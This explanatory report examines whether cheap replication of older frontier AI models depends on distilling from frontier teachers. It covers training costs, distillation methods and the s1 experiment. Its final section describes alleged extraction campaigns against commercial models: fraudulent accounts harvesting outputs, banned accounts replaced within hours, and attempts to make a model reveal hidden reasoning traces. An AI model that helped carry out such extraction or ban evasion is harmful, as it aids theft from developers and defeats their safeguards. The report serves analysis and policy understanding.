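# Does cheap replication of older frontier AI depend on frontier models as teachers?

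## What it costs to match an older frontier model, and what dependence on a teacher means

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at the time. Few companies build such models, and they do so at great expense. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Other developers reach the same capability later and for much less. Some of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

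People disagree about why it costs so little to match an older frontier model. A latecomer has cheaper chips and better algorithms than the pioneer had. It can also use the pioneer's finished model as a teacher, which means training its own model (the student) on the teacher's answers or judgements. If cheap replication depends on such teachers, the leading developers could slow it by restricting access to their models, but restrictions would do little if it depends on chips and independent research.

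### How developers make a language model, and where the money goes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's parameters to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In fine-tuning, they train it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A teacher can write text for pre-training, supply examples for fine-tuning, or grade attempts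 in reinforcement learning.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert that number into money as follows:

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

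Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu put it at 15 to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning, and lower for reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate a lot of text. An Nvidia H800 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations on H800s needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. A latecomer can therefore save by paying less for each operation or by needing fewer operations. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the number of operations needed to match an existing capability level.

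The training run that produces the released model is, however, a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released. They made the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and found that final training runs made up 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These firms also spend more on computing than on salaries. Epoch AI counts $183 million for research computing at Z.ai in the first half of 2025, compared with $72 million for staff.

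These shares matter because the pioneer spends most of its money finding out what works. A follower that gets this knowledge free can skip much of the exploration, so it should spend a larger share of its computing budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Even MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded from the training runs, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they cannot settle whether the prediction holds.

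### Training cost and price of use

The "cost" of an old capability level can mean either the cost of training a model to that level or the price per unit of output from a model that has reached it.

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is a clean case of the first. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, runs nanochat, an open project for training small chat models from scratch. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures: the original run cost about $43,000, and by January 2026 nanochat could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains some of the fall, but not the latest part. Willison (2025) reported that when Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, it needed about 12 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips to slightly outperform GPT-2. Three and a half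 months later, it needed 3.04 hours on the same kind of machine. The $73 covers only the final run, not the many trials by volunteers that made the run so short.

The usual evidence for the second sense is the price developers charge per million tokens. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model available at each date that at least matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

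| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Developer | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November version | OpenAI | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | $0.10 |
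| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | Google | $0.07 |

The price fell nearly 300-fold in under two years. Epoch AI fitted similar trends for six benchmarks at a range of capability levels and found a median decline of 50-fold a year, with individual trends from 9-fold to 900-fold. In data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200-fold a year. The series stops in early 2025 and excludes reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write long intermediate text before answering. The price of a completed task has fallen more slowly.

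How fast prices fall also depends on what one holds fixed. In the single-author preprint *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that the prices of economy models halve every 1.1 years, while flagship prices follow no clear trend. Du groups models by market tier, whereas Epoch AI holds capability constant. Economy models also improve each year, so the price of last year's capability drops much faster than the price of the tier.

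These price drops don't show that training has become cheaper at the same rate. The price of a token has to cover the cost of running the model, which depends mainly on the model's size, the chips and the efficiency of the serving software. A small model is cheap to run but may have been expensive to create, because its developer may have trained it for an unusually long time or on the outputs of a much larger model that somebody had to pay for first. The first step in the table, a tenfold drop in under four months, was between two OpenAI models, so it didn't require an outsider to train a model to GPT-3.5's level.

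Prices also include a margin, which can change so much in a year that a price list is poor evidence of what the seller spends. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, kept 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. Serving customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI thinks shrinking margins may explain part of the price decline in its own series, though it found no clear evidence of this.

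In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) try to remove these factors by looking only at the price trend for open-weight models. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they find a remaining decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms. This is a better guide to technical progress than the raw price, but it concerns the computing needed to run a model, not to train one. Their definition of algorithmic progress also includes both better training data and distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher's outputs. The threefold figure therefore mixes independent discoveries with gains that came from the leaders' models.

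### Where the savings can come from

Some of the savings don't depend on the leading companies' models. Chip makers sell more computing per dollar, researchers outside those companies find better algorithms, and people collect and sort better training text. Savings from better data are the hardest to classify. In March 2026 nanochat's contributors switched to ClimbMix, a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, according to the project's leaderboard as copied on GitLink. The gain would count as independent progress if Nvidia's engineers had selected the text with simple statistics, but part of it depends on a strong language model if one wrote or filtered some of the text. This distinction could decide whether cheap replication depends on frontier models as teachers, since Epoch AI, in a newsletter post on software progress, suspects that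 better data accounts for much of what researchers have been calling algorithmic progress.

Four channels lead back to the leaders.

Rivals can buy ordinary customer access to a frontier model, collect its answers in bulk and use them to train their own models. Anthropic has accused three of its competitors, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone.

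Leading developers can also lower the price of an old capability themselves, even when no rival has caught up, by using their flagship model as the teacher for a smaller one and selling the smaller one cheaply. OpenAI's "mini" models are an example. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls it plausible that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from.

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written, rewritten, solved or graded. That model need not be at the frontier or belong to a competitor. Developers may also train on synthetic data without choosing to, because the web now contains a great deal of model-written text. The testing firm Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, since Z.ai could have picked up model-written text from the web without targeting Claude.

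The last channel is knowledge. Methods spread through papers, rumours and employees who change jobs, and a developer can learn a good deal just from seeing that something works. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, named after the time that other runners soon beat once one man had done it. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had reasoning models too. This channel involves no teacher in the sense used here, and it would stay open even if the leading developers hid every output.

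### Three senses of dependence

Saying that a cheap model "depends" on a teacher can mean that its developer used one, that replication would have cost more without one, or that replication would have been impossible without one. Training records can establish that a developer used a teacher. Showing that the teacher saved money requires knowing what the developer would have done without it and what that would have cost. Showing that replication would have been impossible requires ruling out every alternative.

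Suppose a hobbyist trains a model to GPT-2's level for $73 and wants it to hold a conversation. She pays $20 for a frontier model to write 5,000 short dialogues and fine-tunes her model on them, although volunteers have already published a free set that would have worked just as well. She has used a teacher, but she could have finished without it and spent $20 less. If the free set did not exist and human writers charged $2 a dialogue, the alternative would cost $10,000. The teacher would then save her $9,980, but she could still replicate the older model without it.

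Real cases can resemble the second version. According to figures in Epoch AI's post on software progress, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, and used 3% as much training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Whether to include it depends on whether the teacher would have existed anyway.

The claim that a developer could not have reached a frontier level without a teacher is nearly always false if taken literally, because the first developer to reach each level had no stronger model from another company to learn from. OpenAI was in this position when it trained GPT-2. The claim is worth arguing about only when it is limited to a particular developer, budget and deadline. A log of 13 million exchanges with Claude would prove that MiniMax used Claude, but not how much MiniMax would have spent without those exchanges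 or whether an older open-weight model would have worked as well.

There are four main views on where the savings come from. The first is that rivals catch up mainly by training on the outputs of frontier models, so spending on each flagship partly subsidizes its imitators. The second is that the cheap models are mostly compressed versions of the leaders' own flagships, and that the leaders themselves drive the price down. The third attributes most of the savings to the rivals' own reinforcement learning and research, and treats teacher outputs as a convenient starting point that they could replace. The fourth attributes the savings to published methods and to the proof that a capability is achievable, both of which would still help followers who never saw a frontier model's outputs.

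## How a stronger model's outputs make a student cheaper to train

A teacher can lower a rival's costs only if its outputs contain something that ordinary training text lacks or that would take more computing to learn from ordinary text. The idea that a model's outputs contain something like this is older than chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described a method, which they called distillation, for replacing large, slow models with small ones that a company could afford to run for many users.

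### What a probability distribution adds to a correct answer

A network that chooses among options, such as the possible next tokens in a text, first computes a score for each one, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors add a temperature, $T$, to the usual conversion:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. The temperature is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so very small probabilities become large enough to affect training.

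Suppose a teacher reads "She poured the tea into a" and has to choose among three tokens.

| Next token | Correct-answer label | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 100% | 8 | 99.33% | 73.1% |
| mug | 0% | 3 | 0.67% | 20.9% |
| shoe | 0% | −2 | 0.0045% | 6.0% |

An untrained student gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third. Training moves each token's logit in proportion to the difference between the student's probability for that token and the target probability. If the target is the correct-answer label, the logits for "mug" and "shoe" go down by the same amount, as though they were equally bad answers. If the target is the teacher's distribution at a temperature of 4, the logit for "shoe" goes down more than twice as much as the logit for "mug". The student therefore learns from one sentence that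 mugs are more plausible containers for tea than shoes. Without the teacher, it would need many sentences about tea, mugs and shoes to learn this.

The full loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, combines both targets:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\Bigl(-\sum_i y_i \log q_i(1)\Bigr) + \lambda\,T^2\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\Bigr)$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$ are $p_i(T)$ and $q_i(T)$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the teacher. The factor $T^2$ compensates for a high temperature, which shrinks the teacher's influence on the student's parameters by about the same factor. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher.

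"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a small student network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone, and a larger teacher network made 67. The student made only 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. When trained this way without any images of a 3, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a single bias term was corrected, because the teacher's probabilities for the other digits showed which of them looked a little like a 3.

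"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" argues that soft targets, the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer, could make training cheaper because they hold more information per example and produce updates that vary less from one example to the next. A small model can therefore often learn from much less data. But the paper's speech-recognition experiment saved money only on running the model. The researchers trained ten models, averaged their predictions, and trained an eleventh to imitate the average. The eleventh kept more than 80% of the gain in accuracy, but producing it took eleven training runs instead of one.

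### What a customer can do with text alone

Most commercial developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text and receives text back. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes these interfaces as hiding the next-token probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that matching a teacher's next-token probabilities requires access to the inside of the model, while training on its text does not.

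Text still gives evidence about the teacher's distribution, because the teacher draws each token from that distribution. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company that offers a training service, points out that training on sampled text has the same objective, on average, as training on the full probabilities. Learning from samples is slower, though. In the tea example, the teacher would write "mug" about once in 150 attempts and "shoe" once in 22,000, so a student would need to see hundreds of samples before it had any sign that "mug" was likelier than "shoe".

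The simplest way to use a teacher's text is to collect questions, send them to the teacher and fine-tune the student to reproduce the replies. A developer may not even have to pay for access to the teacher, since Gudibande and colleagues assembled most of their data from ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online.

A student model can learn far more from each question if it is trained on the teacher's reasoning trace, the text the teacher writes before its answer, than if it is trained on the answer alone. The trace includes the steps into which the teacher splits a problem and the approaches it tries and abandons. DeepSeek made the small distilled versions of its R1 model this way. The method works only if the teacher's provider shows the trace.

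A developer can also ask the teacher for more answers than it needs and keep only those that pass a check, such as whether the answer matches a known solution or the program runs. The developer still pays for the discarded answers, but the student learns only from the teacher's successes.

Finally, the student can write its own answers and the teacher can grade them, as in the reinforcement learning described earlier. A grade takes few output tokens, but it also contains little information. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a single grade for a long attempt doesn't show which step went wrong.

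### Grading every token of the student's own work

A student that learns only from the teacher's text has another problem. It practises in situations that the teacher gets into, and once it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it is in unfamiliar territory and tends to make more. On-policy distillation deals with this by combining the student's own attempts with detailed marking. The student writes an answer. The teacher reads it in a single pass and computes the probability that it would itself have given to each token. Training then makes tokens less likely where the teacher's probability is lower than the student's, and more likely where it is higher. The quantity to minimise is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between the two distributions:

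$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and the expectation is over text the student wrote. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 0.5%, the penalty is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. If they agree, the penalty is zero. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases where the reasoning goes wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which follows from the earlier text.

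The company tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning on 400,000 problems with a teacher's solutions had brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 more problems brought it to 70%. The company estimates by extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million problems to reach the same score. It calculates that distillation used 9 times less computing than fine-tuning would have if the teacher's solutions already existed, and 30 times less if they had to be generated. Those ratios cover only the step from 60% to 70%. Including the computing for the first 400,000 problems in both totals, with the teacher's share, reduces the saving to roughly fourfold.

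Thinking Machines Lab also quotes figures from the Qwen team. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and reached 67.6% on the same competition, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 and reached 74.4%. Distillation trained the student with about a tenth of the chip-hours, but it requires a teacher that is already good at mathematics.

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and an API that returns only text doesn't provide them. A company that wants to copy a closed rival can therefore train on the rival's answers and any visible traces, filter both, and use the rival's model as a judge. For on-policy distillation, it needs an open-weight teacher or one of its own. Fu, Huang and colleagues list three Chinese models, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, among those whose developers report using this method or a similar one. According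 to Hugging Face, most frontier developers have settled this year on using distillation to merge several specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning, into one. The teachers then belong to the same company as the student.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Whether a teacher saves computing overall depends on whether the student's developer also has to train the teacher. The most careful study of this is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' full probabilities, at a temperature of 1. In some runs the researchers fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and training data, and in others they fixed the student and varied the teacher.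 They measured each model by its cross-entropy on unseen text, where lower is better.

For ordinary training, they use a relation of a kind that was already well established:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are positive constants estimated from the runs. For a student with $N_S$ parameters that trains on $D_S$ tokens from a teacher whose own loss is $L_T$, they fit

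$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

where $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The student's loss is thus the teacher's loss plus a gap. The last bracket shrinks as the student becomes larger or sees more data. The middle factor depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student, and it grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. The fitted relation predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit.

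The teacher's size and training data matter only through $L_T$, so in this setting an expensive teacher has no advantage over a cheaper one that predicts text equally well.

The cost of the whole exercise, in arithmetic operations, is approximately

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 3F(N_S)\,D_S + F(N_T)\left(\delta_{\text{run}}\, D_S + \delta_{\text{train}}\, 3D_T\right)$$

$F(N)$ is the number of operations a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, and $N_T$ and $D_T$ are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the student's developer has to supply the compute for that item and 0 if not. This example uses the rough rule that $F(N)$ is $2N$, which Busbridge and colleagues replace with a more exact formula. For a student with 1 billion parameters that trains on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 10 billion parameters that trained on 200 billion, the four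 possible compute totals are as follows.

| What the student's developer pays for | Operations | Multiple of the student's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Student only, with the teacher's outputs already on file | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Student, plus running an existing teacher | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 4.3 |
| Student, plus training a teacher and storing its outputs | 12.6 × 10²¹ | 21 |
| Student, plus training and running a teacher | 14.6 × 10²¹ | 24 |

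When the teacher's outputs are free, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of computing, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training does at least as well. Distillation helps the student reach its best performance sooner but doesn't expand what a network of that size can represent. The same pattern holds when the developer must pay to run an existing teacher.

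If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student from it, ordinary training produces a better model for the same total compute. The two methods perform equally well only at very large budgets. Busbridge and colleagues remark that it would be odd if training a second model first could beat training directly on the data. Training a teacher becomes worthwhile when the teacher has other uses, for example as a product or as the source of several small models.

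The leading developers have another reason to train the models they use as teachers, since they sell their flagships. A rival that buys outputs through an API pays for the flagship's training only through whatever part of the price recovers that cost. Both save money because someone had a reason to train the teacher besides producing the student. The saving is largest for developers with modest budgets, since those with enough data and computing power could reach the same loss without a teacher.

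That last conclusion may not apply to rivals of today's frontier companies. In these experiments, teacher and student trained on different parts of the same web text collection, so longer training could give the student everything the teacher had learned. A commercial flagship model has also learned from private data and reinforcement learning, and a rival can't make up for those by training on more public text. Busbridge and colleagues didn't test students that learn only from a teacher's text, the case that matters most for API customers. They expect their broader findings to apply there but say they can't be sure. They also note that their web text is poorly suited to studying reasoning.

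### The s1 experiment as an account book

The best-known example of a very cheap student is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for the simplest way to build a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. They published their data, code and model, so we can work out most of the costs.

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers |
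| Teacher | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 32 billion parameters |
| Training | 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about 7 chip-hours |
| AIME 2024 before training | 26.7% |
| AIME 2024 after training | 50.0% |
| The same, with forced extra thinking | 56.7% |

To force extra thinking, the software adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop reasoning, which makes it continue. The teacher scored 60.0%, and o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, scored 44.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences mean little. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the training run cost about $14.

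Most of the spending lies outside those 7 chip-hours. To get 1,000 examples, the researchers had Gemini answer 59,029 questions, with traces averaging about 3,600 tokens. That is about 210 million tokens, of which the final set contains fewer than 5 million. The researchers don't report the bill, but at $1 per million tokens, it would have been about $210, or fifteen times the cost of the training run. They also ran two Qwen models on the questions left after an initial clean-up to identify those that were too easy. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second commercial model, graded these roughly 100,000 attempts and sorted the remaining questions by subject.

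To show that 1,000 examples were enough, they fine-tuned the same base model on all 59,000, which took 394 chip-hours and produced scores close to those from the small set. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen by other rules mostly did worse, and a random selection reached only 36.7% on AIME 2024. The choice of examples therefore mattered a good deal, and someone who bought 1,000 Gemini traces without selecting them carefully would probably have got a weaker model for their money.

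The base model is by far the largest omission. Ordinary training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each trillion tokens of pre-training for a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. That costs around $420,000 under the same chip assumptions as before, and Muennighoff and colleagues mention that pre-training spans trillions of tokens. The $14 run thus depended on at least several hundred thousand dollars of computing that Alibaba had paid for and given away, not counting anything Google spent on Gemini.

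Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned to reason from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning merely activated this ability. Their own grading fits this hypothesis, since it found only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the training traces correct. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, states the hypothesis more confidently. But the choice of teacher also mattered. A week after the first release, the team replaced Gemini's traces with traces from DeepSeek's R1 for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training. Without forced extra thinking, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. Traces from Claude 3.7 gave worse results than those from R1. If fine-tuning only activated an existing ability, one would expect less difference between teachers. The best of the three teachers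 was an open-weight model, which also matters for whether cheap replication depends on frontier models as teachers.

### Where imitation stops working

Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improved, the student improved up to a point and then got worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. They explain it with a simplified mathematical model in which teacher and student both approximate a target by adding up building blocks. The teacher can use more blocks than the student, but the total weight it can put on them is limited. A stronger teacher puts some of that weight on blocks the student doesn't have, which leaves less for the ones they share. The student then copies a version of the target that is worse in the only parts it can reproduce. A teacher can become too strong for its student through longer training as well as greater size. A developer with little computing power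 and a small student may do best with a teacher well below the frontier.

On-policy distillation has similar limits. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it succeeds only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher can do something the student has not already met in training. A higher test score is not enough, and teachers from the same family with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters were indistinguishable to the student. But a teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the teacher was a copy of the student with extra training on school mathematics problems, and the students outperformed it.

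The best-known warning against imitation dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release, when several groups claimed that small open models had nearly caught up with it by training on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. At first the results looked excellent. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

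The imitation models improved little or not at all on benchmarks of knowledge and programming. On factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained model did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model, and almost all its answers had an authoritative tone. Many of the imitation models' answers were confidently wrong, and the crowd workers often didn't notice. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, and that spending money on better base models would achieve more than spending it on imitation.

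The researchers did find that narrow imitation worked. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers of the same type as the test raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 22 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 27. They left open whether a teacher would be more useful for giving feedback than for supplying text.

The s1 result overturns the pessimistic conclusion for mathematics, since every answer in the competition is a number and a confident tone earns no marks. But it is compatible with the reasoning behind that conclusion. The s1 experiment started from a much stronger base model, concentrated on difficult problems with definite answers, and trained the student on the teacher's working as well as its answers. Neither experiment shows that a small amount of imitation can supply broad knowledge that the base model lacks. Thinking Machines Lab had the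 same problem when it built an assistant for its own staff. On-policy distillation can strengthen only what the student already writes some of the time, so the company first had to train the model on its internal documents. A rival with a weak base model likewise has to pay for better pre-training before a teacher's answers are of much use.

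## The view that rivals catch up by training on frontier outputs

Several Chinese developers already have base models strong enough to learn a good deal from a teacher model. OpenAI, Anthropic and some US officials believe these developers have come close to the frontier largely by training on the outputs of American models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic disputes the view that Chinese developers' rapid progress shows that US restrictions on their access to advanced chips don't work. It says this progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese firms could do alone. Anthropic adds that extracting capabilities on a large scale also takes advanced chips, which it counts as another reason to restrict them.

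### Why rivals would want a frontier teacher

Chinese developers are short of chips, and access to a frontier model lets them use someone else's. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open-weight model Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, although he doubts that distillation was crucial to these firms. Some of them have more money than they can spend on research computing. He argues that getting into a banned API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and getting them running. API customers also pay only for what they use, whereas a large cluster requires a heavy financial commitment.

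A developer can then reuse each answer repeatedly. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, a former Alibaba engineer described the attraction. An American model solves a difficult problem once, and a Chinese team keeps the useful examples and trains its own system on them.

The argument also partly applies to reinforcement learning. The model being trained has to learn from its own attempts, but a rival can use a frontier model to help with everything else. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against lists of criteria, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, supply solutions and score training data.

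Supporters of this view also point to the effort rivals allegedly make to get frontier outputs. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security, a law and policy forum, describes new accounts replacing banned ones within hours. This suggests that the companies valued the outputs more than the effort of getting them. But that effort may have been small compared with their research budgets, so the benefit may have been small too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot would gather such outputs even if they helped only a little.

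### The accusations, from January 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model R1 (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Lambert, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had got OpenAI's models to reveal reasoning traces normally hidden from customers.

A year later, on 12 February 2026, OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that OpenAI had linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees and believed that other Chinese companies and university laboratories were collecting outputs useful for building competing models. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best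 AI Models*, an essay that supports the accusers, describes what OpenAI found as an attempt to recreate its whole training pipeline. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that Google complained in the same week about a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model.

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax's exchanges, more than 13 million of them, concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered those subjects too, along with data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, which included, besides grading, requests for reasoning on varied tasks and for inoffensive replies to questions that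 are politically sensitive in China.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, information recorded about each request and traces of their infrastructure. In Moonshot's case, some of these data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and other companies had sometimes seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and says the timing fitted the company's public plans.

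In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He conceded that the resulting models didn't fully match the originals' performance, but argued that they could appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Trump was about to travel to Beijing to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. According to TechRadar, the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

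In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distillation. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong new model, Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. OpenAI was more cautious than the government. Its president, Greg Brockman, said hours later that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

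The US government made its strongest claim on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running distillation campaigns since 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies judged that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

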